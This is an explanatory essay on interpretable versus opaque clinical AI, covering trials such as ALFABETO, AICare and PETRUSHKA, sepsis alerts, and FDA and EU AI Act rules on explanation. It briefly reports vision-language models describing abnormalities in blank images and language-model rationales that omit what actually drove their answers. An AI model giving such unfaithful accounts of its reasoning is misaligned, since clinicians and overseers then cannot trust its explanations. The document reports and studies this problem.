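Written descriptions of images can be even less reliable. In *Are Large Vision Language Models Truly Grounded in Medical Images?* (2025), several models confidently described abnormalities when given a blank image instead of a heart tracing. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) found that models' answers, confidence and explanations were largely disconnected from the scans. The three could still agree with one another, so their consistency does not prove that the model used the scan.

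### Does a readable model have to be less accurate?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019) that interpretable models are often just as accurate as opaque ones. Where that is true, hospitals would have little reason to accept these hidden steps.

Part of the argument is that a post-hoc explanation simpler than an opaque model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. For example, the ALFABETO project had an opaque model alongside the Bayesian network, and used a method called AraucanaXAI to explain the opaque model's predictions with small decision trees. The trees agreed with the model for 48 of the 50 patients in a later study. For the other two, a doctor would have read reasons for the opposite prediction.

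Rudin's argument about accuracy mainly concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as age or a blood test result. Rudin writes that simple and complex models often perform about equally well on such data once it has been carefully prepared. The theoretical reason is that a dataset usually allows many models with nearly the same accuracy, and a large set of good models is likely to include a simple one. Readable models also help analysts find mistakes in the data, and correcting those mistakes can make the final model more accurate.

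Evidence from patient records mostly supports this. The additive models for pneumonia and for readmission to intensive care performed as well as opaque ones or slightly better. But a model can be readable in principle and still have too many parts for anyone to read. The additive model of deaths in intensive care lost some accuracy when researchers removed most of its features, so the loss of accuracy may come from making a model short enough to read.

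AICare's risk model predicted deaths among kidney patients better than an earlier system, with an AUC of 0.898 against 0.877. Both were opaque neural networks, so the result doesn't show how an interpretable model would compare on records that follow patients over many visits.

The case is weaker for images. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* explains that a poorly designed concept model can be more accurate than a well-designed one because it passes extra information through its findings. Preventing this can reduce accuracy, at least until someone adds the missing findings. Rudin also points to networks that classify an image by comparing parts of it with typical examples. A doctor can look at the examples, but opaque layers still determine what counts as similar.

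With text, whether interpretable methods can match opaque ones depends on the task. In the diabetes project, readable message categories worked better than automatic features, though the researchers had data from few patients. ChatGPT-5 answered 92% of Afolabi and colleagues' exam questions correctly, and a short list of rules seems unlikely to come close on questions that could be about any disease.

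Choosing among four kinds of exercise message from three questionnaire scores is much more like the tabular problems, so there is little reason to expect an opaque model to choose better from those scores alone. A language model might choose better by using what people write about their day, but in the exercise study its choices had no detectable advantage over the bandit's.

### ALFABETO: clinicians preferred the explained opaque model

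A model that researchers call interpretable may still be hard for clinicians to use. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, asked five infectious disease specialists and five emergency doctors to assess ten ALFABETO patients each. For every patient, the doctors saw the Bayesian network's prediction and explanation, as well as the opaque model's prediction with two post-hoc explanations, from SHAP and AraucanaXAI. They rated how understandable each explanation was and how much it helped them decide.

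Only one of the two models, the Bayesian network, was interpretable by design, and it had the lowest ratings. The doctors preferred SHAP for about 58% of the patients. Two doctors talked through their thinking as they worked. They spent an average of 17 seconds on SHAP, 20–30 on the Bayesian network and more than 30 on AraucanaXAI's trees, and they often skipped the network because they found it hard to understand. The emergency doctor liked the trees, which resembled the flowcharts that emergency doctors use.

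This is evidence against the particular display more than against interpretable models in general. A Bayesian network is harder to understand than a short list of rules, and Bergomi and colleagues acknowledge that their training video may not have explained it well enough. The ratings also measured the doctors' preferences, not whether any explanation improved their decisions.

The doctors agreed with the predictions 86% of the time, although the researchers had deliberately chosen cases so that half the predictions were wrong. Even if the doctors accepted every correct prediction, they must have accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. This apparent over-reliance may be less serious than it looks, because "wrong" means that the prediction differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, and either decision could have been reasonable for some of those patients. The study can't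 show whether the interpretable model led to more or less over-reliance than the opaque one, because the doctors didn't record a decision before seeing the predictions and judged each patient after reading all three explanations.

### AICare: less effort and more confidence

AICare combines two opaque models, a neural network and a language model, with displays that clinicians can explore. The neural network uses a patient's records over time to predict the risk of death within a year or of premature birth. It also gives each feature an importance score, which clinicians can view next to graphs of the patient's test results. The language model then turns the scores and predictions into a short summary with advice.

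Sixteen clinicians and trainees assessed five patients with AICare and five with an ordinary table of the same records, in varying order.

| Measure | Records only | AICare |
|---|---|---|
| Mental workload (0 to 100) | 47.5 | 41.6 |
| Confidence (1 to 5) | 3.29 | 3.71 |
| Time per patient, 12 participants | 113 seconds | 118 seconds |
| Correct risk assessments, 8 participants | 62.5% | 72.5% |

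The changes in workload and confidence were statistically significant, but the increase in accuracy, from 25 to 29 correct assessments out of 40, was not (p = 0.62). Accuracy rose from 56% to 80% among the five senior participants and fell from 73% to 60% among the three junior ones, while confidence rose in both groups. The groups are far too small to show that AICare harms junior doctors, but a junior doctor who becomes more confident without becoming more accurate may be less likely to ask for help.

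If such a difference is real, it may be because junior clinicians checked the AI's evidence less often and so got less protection from being able to check it. In screen recordings, senior clinicians inspected points on the risk graph more than three times as often as junior ones, though the recordings included only three juniors.

Participants rated the risk graph (83 out of 100) and the list of important features (81) slightly more useful than the language model's summary (78). One chief physician called the summary's suggestions "boilerplate". Because the comparison condition had no AI, the study can't separate the effects of the predictions, the graphs and the text, and better graphs alone might have reduced the workload.

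### PETRUSHKA: a better outcome without a readable prediction

PETRUSHKA, a tool for choosing antidepressants, has the strongest evidence of benefit to patients among these systems. Ostinelli, Jaquiery and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising Antidepressant Treatment for Unipolar Depression*, explain how it works:

1. The patient enters details such as age, symptoms and past treatment, and says which side effects they most want to avoid. The clinician adds medical information and can rule out unsuitable drugs.
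2. A model that combines regression with a neural network predicts how severe the patient's depression would be after eight weeks on fluoxetine, a common antidepressant. The developers built it from the records of 187,757 patients.
3. The software adjusts that prediction for each other drug, using differences between drugs in clinical trials. Similar methods predict the chance of stopping treatment and of each side effect.
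4. The software combines the predictions into a score from 0 to 1. Symptom relief, the chance of staying on the drug and side effects each count for a third, and the patient's preferences decide how the last third is divided among particular side effects.

The opaque neural network supplies predictions, and a simple weighted score ranks the drugs. A psychiatrist could object that symptom relief should count for more than a third of the score, but would find it much harder to question why the network predicts that a particular patient will do badly.

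The screen shows even less than the method would allow. The clinician and patient see the three highest-ranked drugs, up to five blue dots showing how strongly the tool recommends each, and the predicted chances of the chosen side effects. A drug's name appears only after they select it. The clinician can also view predictions for all 30 side effects. The screens that Ostinelli and colleagues describe help people compare the options, but they don't show which of the patient's characteristics affected the ranking, so they don't explain the prediction.

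In *A Decision-Support System to Personalize Antidepressant Treatment in Major Depressive Disorder*, Cipriani, Barros Parron Fernandes and colleagues randomised 540 adults in Brazil, Canada and the UK to the PETRUSHKA system or usual care. By eight weeks, 17% of the PETRUSHKA group had stopped their antidepressant, compared with 27% of the usual-care group (adjusted relative risk 0.62, 95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.88).

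Symptoms did not differ significantly at eight weeks. At 24 weeks, the average depression score was 7.1 out of 27 with PETRUSHKA and 9.2 with usual care. But the 24-week comparison includes only 129 people from each group, fewer than half of those randomised, and those who remained may have differed from those who dropped out. Patients and clinicians also knew who was using the tool, which could have affected persistence with treatment and reported symptoms.

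The benefit appeared among patients in primary care, where 16% stopped with PETRUSHKA and 28% without it. Psychiatric Times' *Antidepressant Treatment Personalized by Preference, Not Pharmacogenomics* (2026) reports no significant difference among psychiatrists' patients, and quotes an editorial suggesting that psychiatrists' experience leaves less room for improvement. That may be true, but judging from the published totals, psychiatrists treated only 33 of the patients in the analysis. Five of 15 stopped with the tool and three of 18 without it. These numbers are too small to show whether the tool helps psychiatrists' patients.

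It is also unclear which part of PETRUSHKA helped. The tool takes about three minutes, according to the University of Oxford's *Digital tool that personalises antidepressant treatment significantly improves outcomes* (2026), and the clinician and patient use it together. Discussing side effects might alone make patients more willing to continue treatment. Cipriani says in HCPLive's *PETRUSHKA Tool Improves Antidepressant Continuation, With Andrea Cipriani, MD, PhD* that the trial can't separate this effect from better matching of drugs to patients, but that a factorial trial could. Such a trial might randomise separately whether patients receive the algorithm's ranking and whether they have a structured discussion of preferences.

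Patients in the PETRUSHKA group most often received mirtazapine, escitalopram or vortioxetine, while those in usual care most often received sertraline, citalopram or fluoxetine. If patients tolerate the first three drugs better on average, doctors could get some of the benefit by prescribing them more often, without predictions for individual patients.

### Whether the combination itself helps

None of these three studies shows that the hybrid structure itself caused a benefit. AICare's comparison group had no AI, PETRUSHKA's had usual care, and the ALFABETO doctors saw the interpretable and opaque models side by side. The exercise study came closer, because it compared a hybrid with a language model alone, but it detected no benefit.

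Researchers could run a more direct test with PETRUSHKA. They would randomise patients to rankings from the current model or from a readable regression, and keep the questions, drugs and screen the same. If the results were equally good, clinics could use the readable version. To find out whether readability itself helps, researchers would also need to compare clinicians who can inspect how the regression produced its ranking with clinicians who see only the ranking.

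## What decides whether clinical AI is adopted

The PETRUSHKA tool kept more patients on their antidepressants in a trial, but clinics may still choose not to use it. Clinicians can say they would use a tool, use it because they are in a study, or keep using it in routine care. Only the last of these is adoption, and it is the hardest to measure.

The blood-product experiment measured clinicians' intention to use the system, by asking whether they would like to use it frequently, and their use of it during the study, by recording how far they moved toward the AI's advice. It could not show whether they would still read the explanations on a busy ward a year later.

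### What people say they would choose

*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* cites a survey by Diprose and colleagues in which 88% of 170 physicians preferred explainable AI. The physicians were not asked whether they would still prefer it if it were less accurate.

In the paper's own study, two citizens' juries, in which members of the public hear evidence and then deliberate, considered that trade-off. In healthcare scenarios, the jurors generally favoured accuracy. The researchers point out that patients already depend on other people's decisions, so relying on an opaque system changes less for them than for physicians. Physicians also have to answer for their decisions and may want to explain an AI's recommendation to a patient, so they could reasonably value explanations more than the jurors did.

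A choice experiment with the public seems to contradict the juries. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, respondents chose between hypothetical AI systems that differed in six attributes. Whether a physician stayed responsible for the decision accounted for 46.8% of the weight in their choices, whether they got an explanation accounted for 27.3%, and the AI's performance accounted for only 6.6%.

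The low figure for performance depends heavily on which options the researchers offered. In this kind of experiment, analysts estimate a score for every level of every attribute, and usually calculate an attribute's importance as

importance = (highest score − lowest score for the attribute) / (sum of these differences over all attributes)

The researchers acknowledge that no system in the experiment performed worse than physicians, and that including one would probably have changed the result. The last column of the table shows what would happen if including one had made the difference for performance six times as large and nothing else had changed.

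| Attribute | Importance in the study | Importance with a worse AI among the options (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician responsibility | 46.8% | 35.2% |
| Explanation | 27.3% | 20.5% |
| Performance | 6.6% | 29.8% |
| The other three attributes | 19.3% | 14.5% |

Performance would matter more than explanation even though nobody cared any less about explanations. The experiment therefore shows that people want an explanation from an AI that is at least as good as a doctor, but not that they would accept more wrong diagnoses to get one. The juries considered something closer to that trade-off.

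Many clinicians also put accuracy first. In *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications*, an interview study about software that reads ECGs, most clinicians said they did not need to know how an algorithm reached its decision if high accuracy was guaranteed. Some pointed out that the software they already use gives no reasons. A few wanted explanations, partly to learn an algorithm's weaknesses. The condition about accuracy matters because no hospital can guarantee that a model will be as accurate on its own patients as it was in testing.

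The type of decision also matters. One nurse interviewed for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* saw less need for an explanation when software suggests a bed for a patient than when it distinguishes pneumonia from another lung disease. By that standard, clinicians might not ask for much explanation of a daily exercise message, since a poorly chosen message usually does little harm.

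Clinicians in these studies never had to choose between an explanation and either a lighter workload or protection from lawsuits. The closest evidence on workload comes from the heart-tracing interviews, in which one clinician wanted to know less because "we are overwhelmed with so many things". The weight that the public gave to physician responsibility suggests that patients want doctors to answer for decisions, but it doesn't show what doctors would want in return.

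*Understanding Physician’s Perspectives on AI in Health Care* is a protocol for an experiment testing how information affects physicians' choices. The plan is to recruit 420 US physicians and show them a fictional case in three stages. Each stage would randomly vary one factor: whether the clinical risk is high or low, whether the physician gets more or less information about the AI, and whether the AI is more or less certain. About 210 physicians would see each version of a stage, enough to detect a difference of roughly 14 percentage points in the share who accept the tool, if about half accept it overall. The experiment would still measure only what physicians say they intend to do, and it does not vary accuracy, workload or liability.

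Intentions and attitudes can be poor guides to behaviour. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, a 2023 experiment on prescribing in intensive care, found that AI recommendations strongly influenced the doses doctors chose. Adding a simple explanation made no substantial difference, and doctors' attitudes to AI did not predict how much it influenced them. A hospital that surveyed these doctors' attitudes before buying the system would have learned little about how they would use it.

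### Sepsis alerts in routine care

Sepsis alerts are among the best-studied examples of clinical AI in daily use. Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection, and early antibiotics can save lives. Many hospitals therefore run software that monitors patients' records for signs of it.

TREWS, a sepsis alert system developed at Johns Hopkins University, ran in five US hospitals. Katharine Henry and colleagues reported in Nature Medicine in 2022 that clinicians evaluated 89% of its alerts, a high rate for a type of software that hospital staff often ignore. In a companion paper, Roy Adams and colleagues found that patients with sepsis were less likely to die if a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. The comparison was not randomised, and wards that answer alerts quickly may also give better care in other ways.

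Henry and colleagues also interviewed clinicians who used TREWS. They concluded that clinicians can come to trust such a system without a deep understanding of machine learning, through experience with it, validation, expert endorsement and a design that leaves them in control. These interviews are better evidence about adoption than a survey about hypothetical AI, because they concern a tool in real use. But they cannot show whether a more readable model would have changed adoption.

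Duke University's Sepsis Watch went further without an interpretable model. It uses deep learning, and its developers relied more on working relationships than on explanations of individual predictions. Specialist nurses watched a dashboard and phoned the emergency department's doctors about patients at risk. A doctor who doubted an alert could discuss the patient with a colleague, which may be more useful than a chart of influential features. This arrangement also costs more, because the hospital has to pay the nurses. If a hospital copied the model without the nurses and its staff ignored the alerts, people might blame the model's lack of interpretability when the cause was the missing nurses.

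Hospitals have also adopted sepsis software that was neither explained nor well validated. Hundreds of US hospitals used a sepsis model from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. When Wong and colleagues tested it on about 38,000 hospital stays in Michigan in 2021, it missed 67% of the patients who developed sepsis. The model was a form of logistic regression, which people can normally interpret, but Epic kept the details proprietary. Convenience was probably a major reason hospitals used the model, since it came with the record system.

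Convenience seems to matter for other predictive tools too. In the US health IT office's hospital survey, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic record systems in 2024, up from 66% in 2023. Most of them got it from the company that supplied the record system. The survey counted hospitals, so it doesn't show how many clinicians rely on the predictions.

### Why language models spread among doctors

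The American Medical Association's survey found that physicians' own use of AI had doubled since 2023, and this growth is harder to attribute to hospital purchasing. Much of the recent growth comes from language models, which are opaque. If adoption required interpretability, they would probably not have spread so fast.

Physicians can often check what a language model produces. A doctor who reads a draft note about a patient they have just seen can notice that it records the wrong knee. Other tools, such as OpenEvidence, answer medical questions and cite journal articles or guidelines. The citations let a doctor check whether an answer is right, although they don't show how the model arrived at it. OpenEvidence's developer said in 2025 that more than 40% of US physicians used the tool.

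On this second reading, doctors want transparency about the evidence rather than about the model. This reading fits the trial of atomic fact-checking, in which links to guidelines raised stated trust far more than traditional explanations did. However, the trial measured stated trust, not use, and the usage figures come from surveys and from a company that benefits from reporting high use. Nobody has shown that doctors use a tool for longer because it cites sources. They may use it because it is free, fast and on their phones. Some may also find citations reassuring without opening them.

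The usage figures show that many doctors will use an opaque model for some tasks. They provide little evidence about choosing treatments, since most of the use is for documentation and summaries. Researchers could test the second reading by giving doctors the same answers with and without citations, then recording how often they opened a source and whether they were still using the tool six months later.

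Under either reading, getting the exercise programme adopted does not look easy, because no guideline supports its choice of technique. The programme would need other evidence, such as trial results.

### Whether validation can replace explanation

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that such results are what clinicians should ask for. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 papers on the question and describe London as a leading figure on one side of the debate. The argument runs roughly as follows:

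1. Doctors often do not know why a treatment works. They prescribed lithium and many other drugs for years on the strength of results, without a clear account of the mechanism.
2. Theories about mechanisms are frequently wrong, so careful testing is a better guide to what helps patients than a convincing explanation.
3. A less accurate model leads to more missed diagnoses and unnecessary treatment.
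4. Clinicians should therefore prefer the more accurate model, even if nobody can explain it.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam reached a similar conclusion in The Lancet Digital Health in 2021, but for a different reason. They argued that current explanation methods are too unreliable for individual decisions. A heat map may show that a model used part of a lung without showing whether it was responding to pneumonia there or a flaw in the image. They recommended thorough validation instead. Their argument leaves room for better explanations, whereas London's would apply even to good explanations if providing them reduced accuracy.

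Critics reply that a model's accuracy is less likely than a drug's effect to hold in new settings. One paper in the review describes software for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many of the images from a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. Blackman and Veerapen answer that this is a problem with the model and its training data, and that a plausible explanation can accompany a wrong result in any setting. They seem right about this example, since a trial run at the hospital would have exposed the lighting problem and an explanation of the model's output would not have fixed it.

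Unusual patients are a harder case. A doctor who knows the trials behind lithium can decide not to prescribe it to someone very different from the people in those trials. Blackman and Veerapen point out that doctors can do the same with an opaque model by comparing the patient with its training data. But this works only if the developer discloses who was in the data, and only for the characteristics the developer lists. A doctor could not tell from a table of ages and ethnic groups whether the data included anyone with a patient's rare combination of illnesses.

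The asthma rule shows a more serious limit of validation, because ordinary validation on new records would have confirmed the rule. Validation could have revealed the danger only by testing what happens when doctors act on the predictions, and some patients might have died during that test. Doctors saw the problem just by reading the rule. Validation can therefore replace explanation only if it tests the decisions a model leads to, and even then it makes sense to look for obvious faults first.

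An accurate model may also fail to benefit patients, because clinicians may ignore a good prediction or follow a bad one. Another critic in Blackman and Veerapen's review makes this point against London. It weakens the case for judging models by accuracy alone and supports testing the clinician and the software together. It does not specifically support explanations, which also often lead people to follow bad advice.

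The remaining objections concern responsibility. A doctor who has to answer for a decision may want reasons for it, and a patient who wants to challenge the decision needs to know those reasons. Blackman and Veerapen think many of these arguments confuse using an opaque tool with letting it make the decision. A doctor can weigh an unexplained prediction against other evidence, much as they can follow a clinical guideline without examining every study behind it.

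A second opinion can also correct an AI's decision without explaining why the AI made it. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) describes records from WISeR, a pilot in which AI helps decide whether Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, will pay for a treatment. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and clinician review raised that to 84%. The reviewers therefore reversed about 58% of the cases that the AI had not approved (22 of every 38). The count reveals a serious problem but doesn't show what the AI got wrong.

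Blackman and Veerapen defend opaque tools but find the case against autonomous black boxes compelling. The exercise programme acts autonomously. One poor message does little harm, so requiring an explanation for each message would be excessive. But no doctor weighs the programme's choices against other evidence, so the record of those choices is one of the few ways for anyone to notice a fault.

Validation is also harder for a programme that keeps learning. A trial of a bandit algorithm tests how it learns, but the rule it has learned may be different a month later, so patients may not get the rule used in the trial, as they would with a fixed rule. A programme may also behave differently after its trial if the developer switches to a new language model. Clinics would need to keep checking results for as long as they used either kind of programme.

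### What the rules ask for

Regulators have not settled this argument, but they have written parts of it into law. The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Rule | What people must be able to understand | Status |
|---|---|---|
| US FDA guidance on decision support | A health professional: the basis of a recommendation | Current version issued January 29, 2026 |
| US certification of health record software | Users: 31 facts about each predictive tool supplied with the software | Ends December 28, 2026 |
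| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Hospitals and their staff: how to interpret a high-risk system's output, and its limits | Starts December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 for AI in medical devices |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | A person affected by certain decisions: the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Depends on the high-risk rules; does not cover AI that is high-risk only as a medical device |

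#### The FDA's test

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 took some decision support out of the legal definition of a medical device, as the FDA explains. Readability could matter for one of the four criteria for this exemption, the one on independent review.

In its current guidance, the FDA recommends a plain-language description of the algorithm and its data. It also notes that professionals will understand a recommendation better if they can see how the logic applied to the particular patient, such as which guideline criteria the patient met. A short rule list shows this directly. An opaque model would need an additional explanation, and the experiments with hidden hints suggest that a language model's own rationale may leave out what determined its answer.

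These are recommendations, and developers may use other methods, so readability makes the test easier to pass but is not required.

The FDA does not accept that professionals can review the basis of a recommendation in a critical, time-sensitive situation, however readable the software is, because they are unlikely to have time and people under pressure depend too much on automated advice. This would normally apply to a sepsis alert. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has still not said when a decision counts as time-critical. In the agency's examples, software that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours is a device, while a less immediate prediction from ordinary clinical information may escape enforcement.

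Whether software counts as a device also depends on the type of data it analyses. Software that analyses medical images or continuous glucose readings remains a device, so a rule for the diabetes clinic's sensor data would not be exempt, however readable it was. The guidance lists as exempt software that uses a lung patient's age and average daily steps to give a professional a list of follow-up options, provided it meets the test on independent review.

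That example is close to the exercise programme, except that the software advises a professional. A readable rule could help the programme qualify for the exemption if it ranked the four techniques for a physiotherapist, who then picked one. The programme cannot qualify if it sends the message itself, however readable its rule is.

#### The US certification rule

A second US rule concerned information about the tool rather than its reasoning, so an opaque model could comply. Since January 2025, certified health record software has had to give users "source attributes" for the predictive tools supplied with it. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists some of them, including the developer, the funding source, the intended use and descriptions of the training data. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on the screen or through a link.

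The rule had a wide reach, because 96% of US hospitals had certified records by 2021. But the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the programme, proposed in December 2025 to remove the requirement. One reason, according to ASTP/ONC (2025), was that developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information. The office also had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had ever opened a source attribute. It had once estimated that transparency could save up to $3 billion over ten years by leading hospitals to choose better sepsis models, but found no sign of that benefit.

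This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the requirement had applied for less than a year when the office made its proposal, and a lack of published counts does not show that nobody looked. The report about clinicians' lack of time also came from the companies that had to bear the cost. Still, it is consistent with interviews in which clinicians said they skipped explanations, and supporters of the rule could not cite published evidence of benefit either.

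ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), appeared in the Federal Register on October 28. It removes 14 of the 60 criteria in the health IT certification programme and revises seven, according to *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* (Vaidya, 2026). *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) explains that certification will no longer require developers to display source attributes or manage the risks of their predictive tools. The expected $1.55 billion in savings is for the whole rule, most of which does not concern AI.

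Nonalgorithmic reports that most public comments opposed the removal, and that some argued the information was mainly for the hospital staff who buy and monitor software, not for clinicians at the bedside. This is a good reason not to judge the rule by what doctors open during care. For example, a purchasing committee can reject a tool that its developer never tested on children after reading the information once. Doctors would also need this information to follow Blackman and Veerapen's advice about unusual patients. Hospitals can still demand it in their contracts, but a small hospital may have little power over a large supplier.

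#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies most of its duties to "high-risk" systems. Article 13 requires developers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use them properly, and to supply instructions that cover their accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires them to be designed so that people can oversee them, which includes being able to override them and staying alert to the danger of relying on them too much. Neither article requires the model itself to be readable, so developers will probably argue over how much explanation is enough.

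The EU postponed these duties in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on July 24, 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the new dates are December 2, 2027, for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and August 2, 2028, for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. ComplexDiscovery names medical devices among these products. None of the eight changes Orrick describes rewrites Articles 13, 14 or 86. However, one lets the European Commission limit the Act's duties where a sector's own law contains equivalent requirements for AI, so the duties for medical devices could still shrink before 2028.

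Article 86 gives people a right to a clear explanation of the AI's role in a decision that significantly affects them. It covers only uses listed in Annex III, including deciding who is eligible for public healthcare and sorting emergency patients by urgency. It does not cover systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, which would exclude most software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment. The delay also affects Article 86 in practice, because the right depends on the Act's definition of a high-risk system. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new dates apply to the first three sections of the Act's third chapter, which include that definition.

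Developers also have a reason to sell early. Orrick notes that Annex III systems on the market before the deadline need to comply only if someone substantially modifies them afterwards, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If a system keeps learning, its developer and a regulator might disagree about when the accumulated changes become a substantial modification.

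### How a rule can matter when clinicians do not ask

A rule about transparency can affect adoption without changing any clinician's opinion. Suppose two companies make software that ranks treatments, and the two products are equally accurate and equally liked by doctors. One uses a short additive score and the other a neural network. If the first company can satisfy the FDA's test with a page of plain language, it can start selling without device review. The second may have to spend time and money on review first if it cannot show the basis of its recommendations. Doctors might then mostly use the additive score because their hospital could buy it sooner and for less.

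The law in this example treats explanation and outside review partly as substitutes. Software that professionals can check for themselves may not need the regulator's review. This is a practical answer to the dispute between London and the critics, but it depends on professionals doing the checking. In experiments, some dermatologists, nurses and students accepted wrong advice, which suggests that being able to review a recommendation is a weak safeguard when people are busy or the explanation is persuasive.

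The incentive can also produce the wrong kind of transparency, because a company may find it cheaper to add fluent justifications to an opaque model than to build a readable one. A hospital committee could easily find the justifications more impressive. A buyer who wants to improve an intervention, not just approve its recommendations, would have to ask for more than any of these rules require. For a programme like the one in the exercise study, a contract could require access to the selection rule, the probability of each choice, the messages sent and the outcomes that followed.
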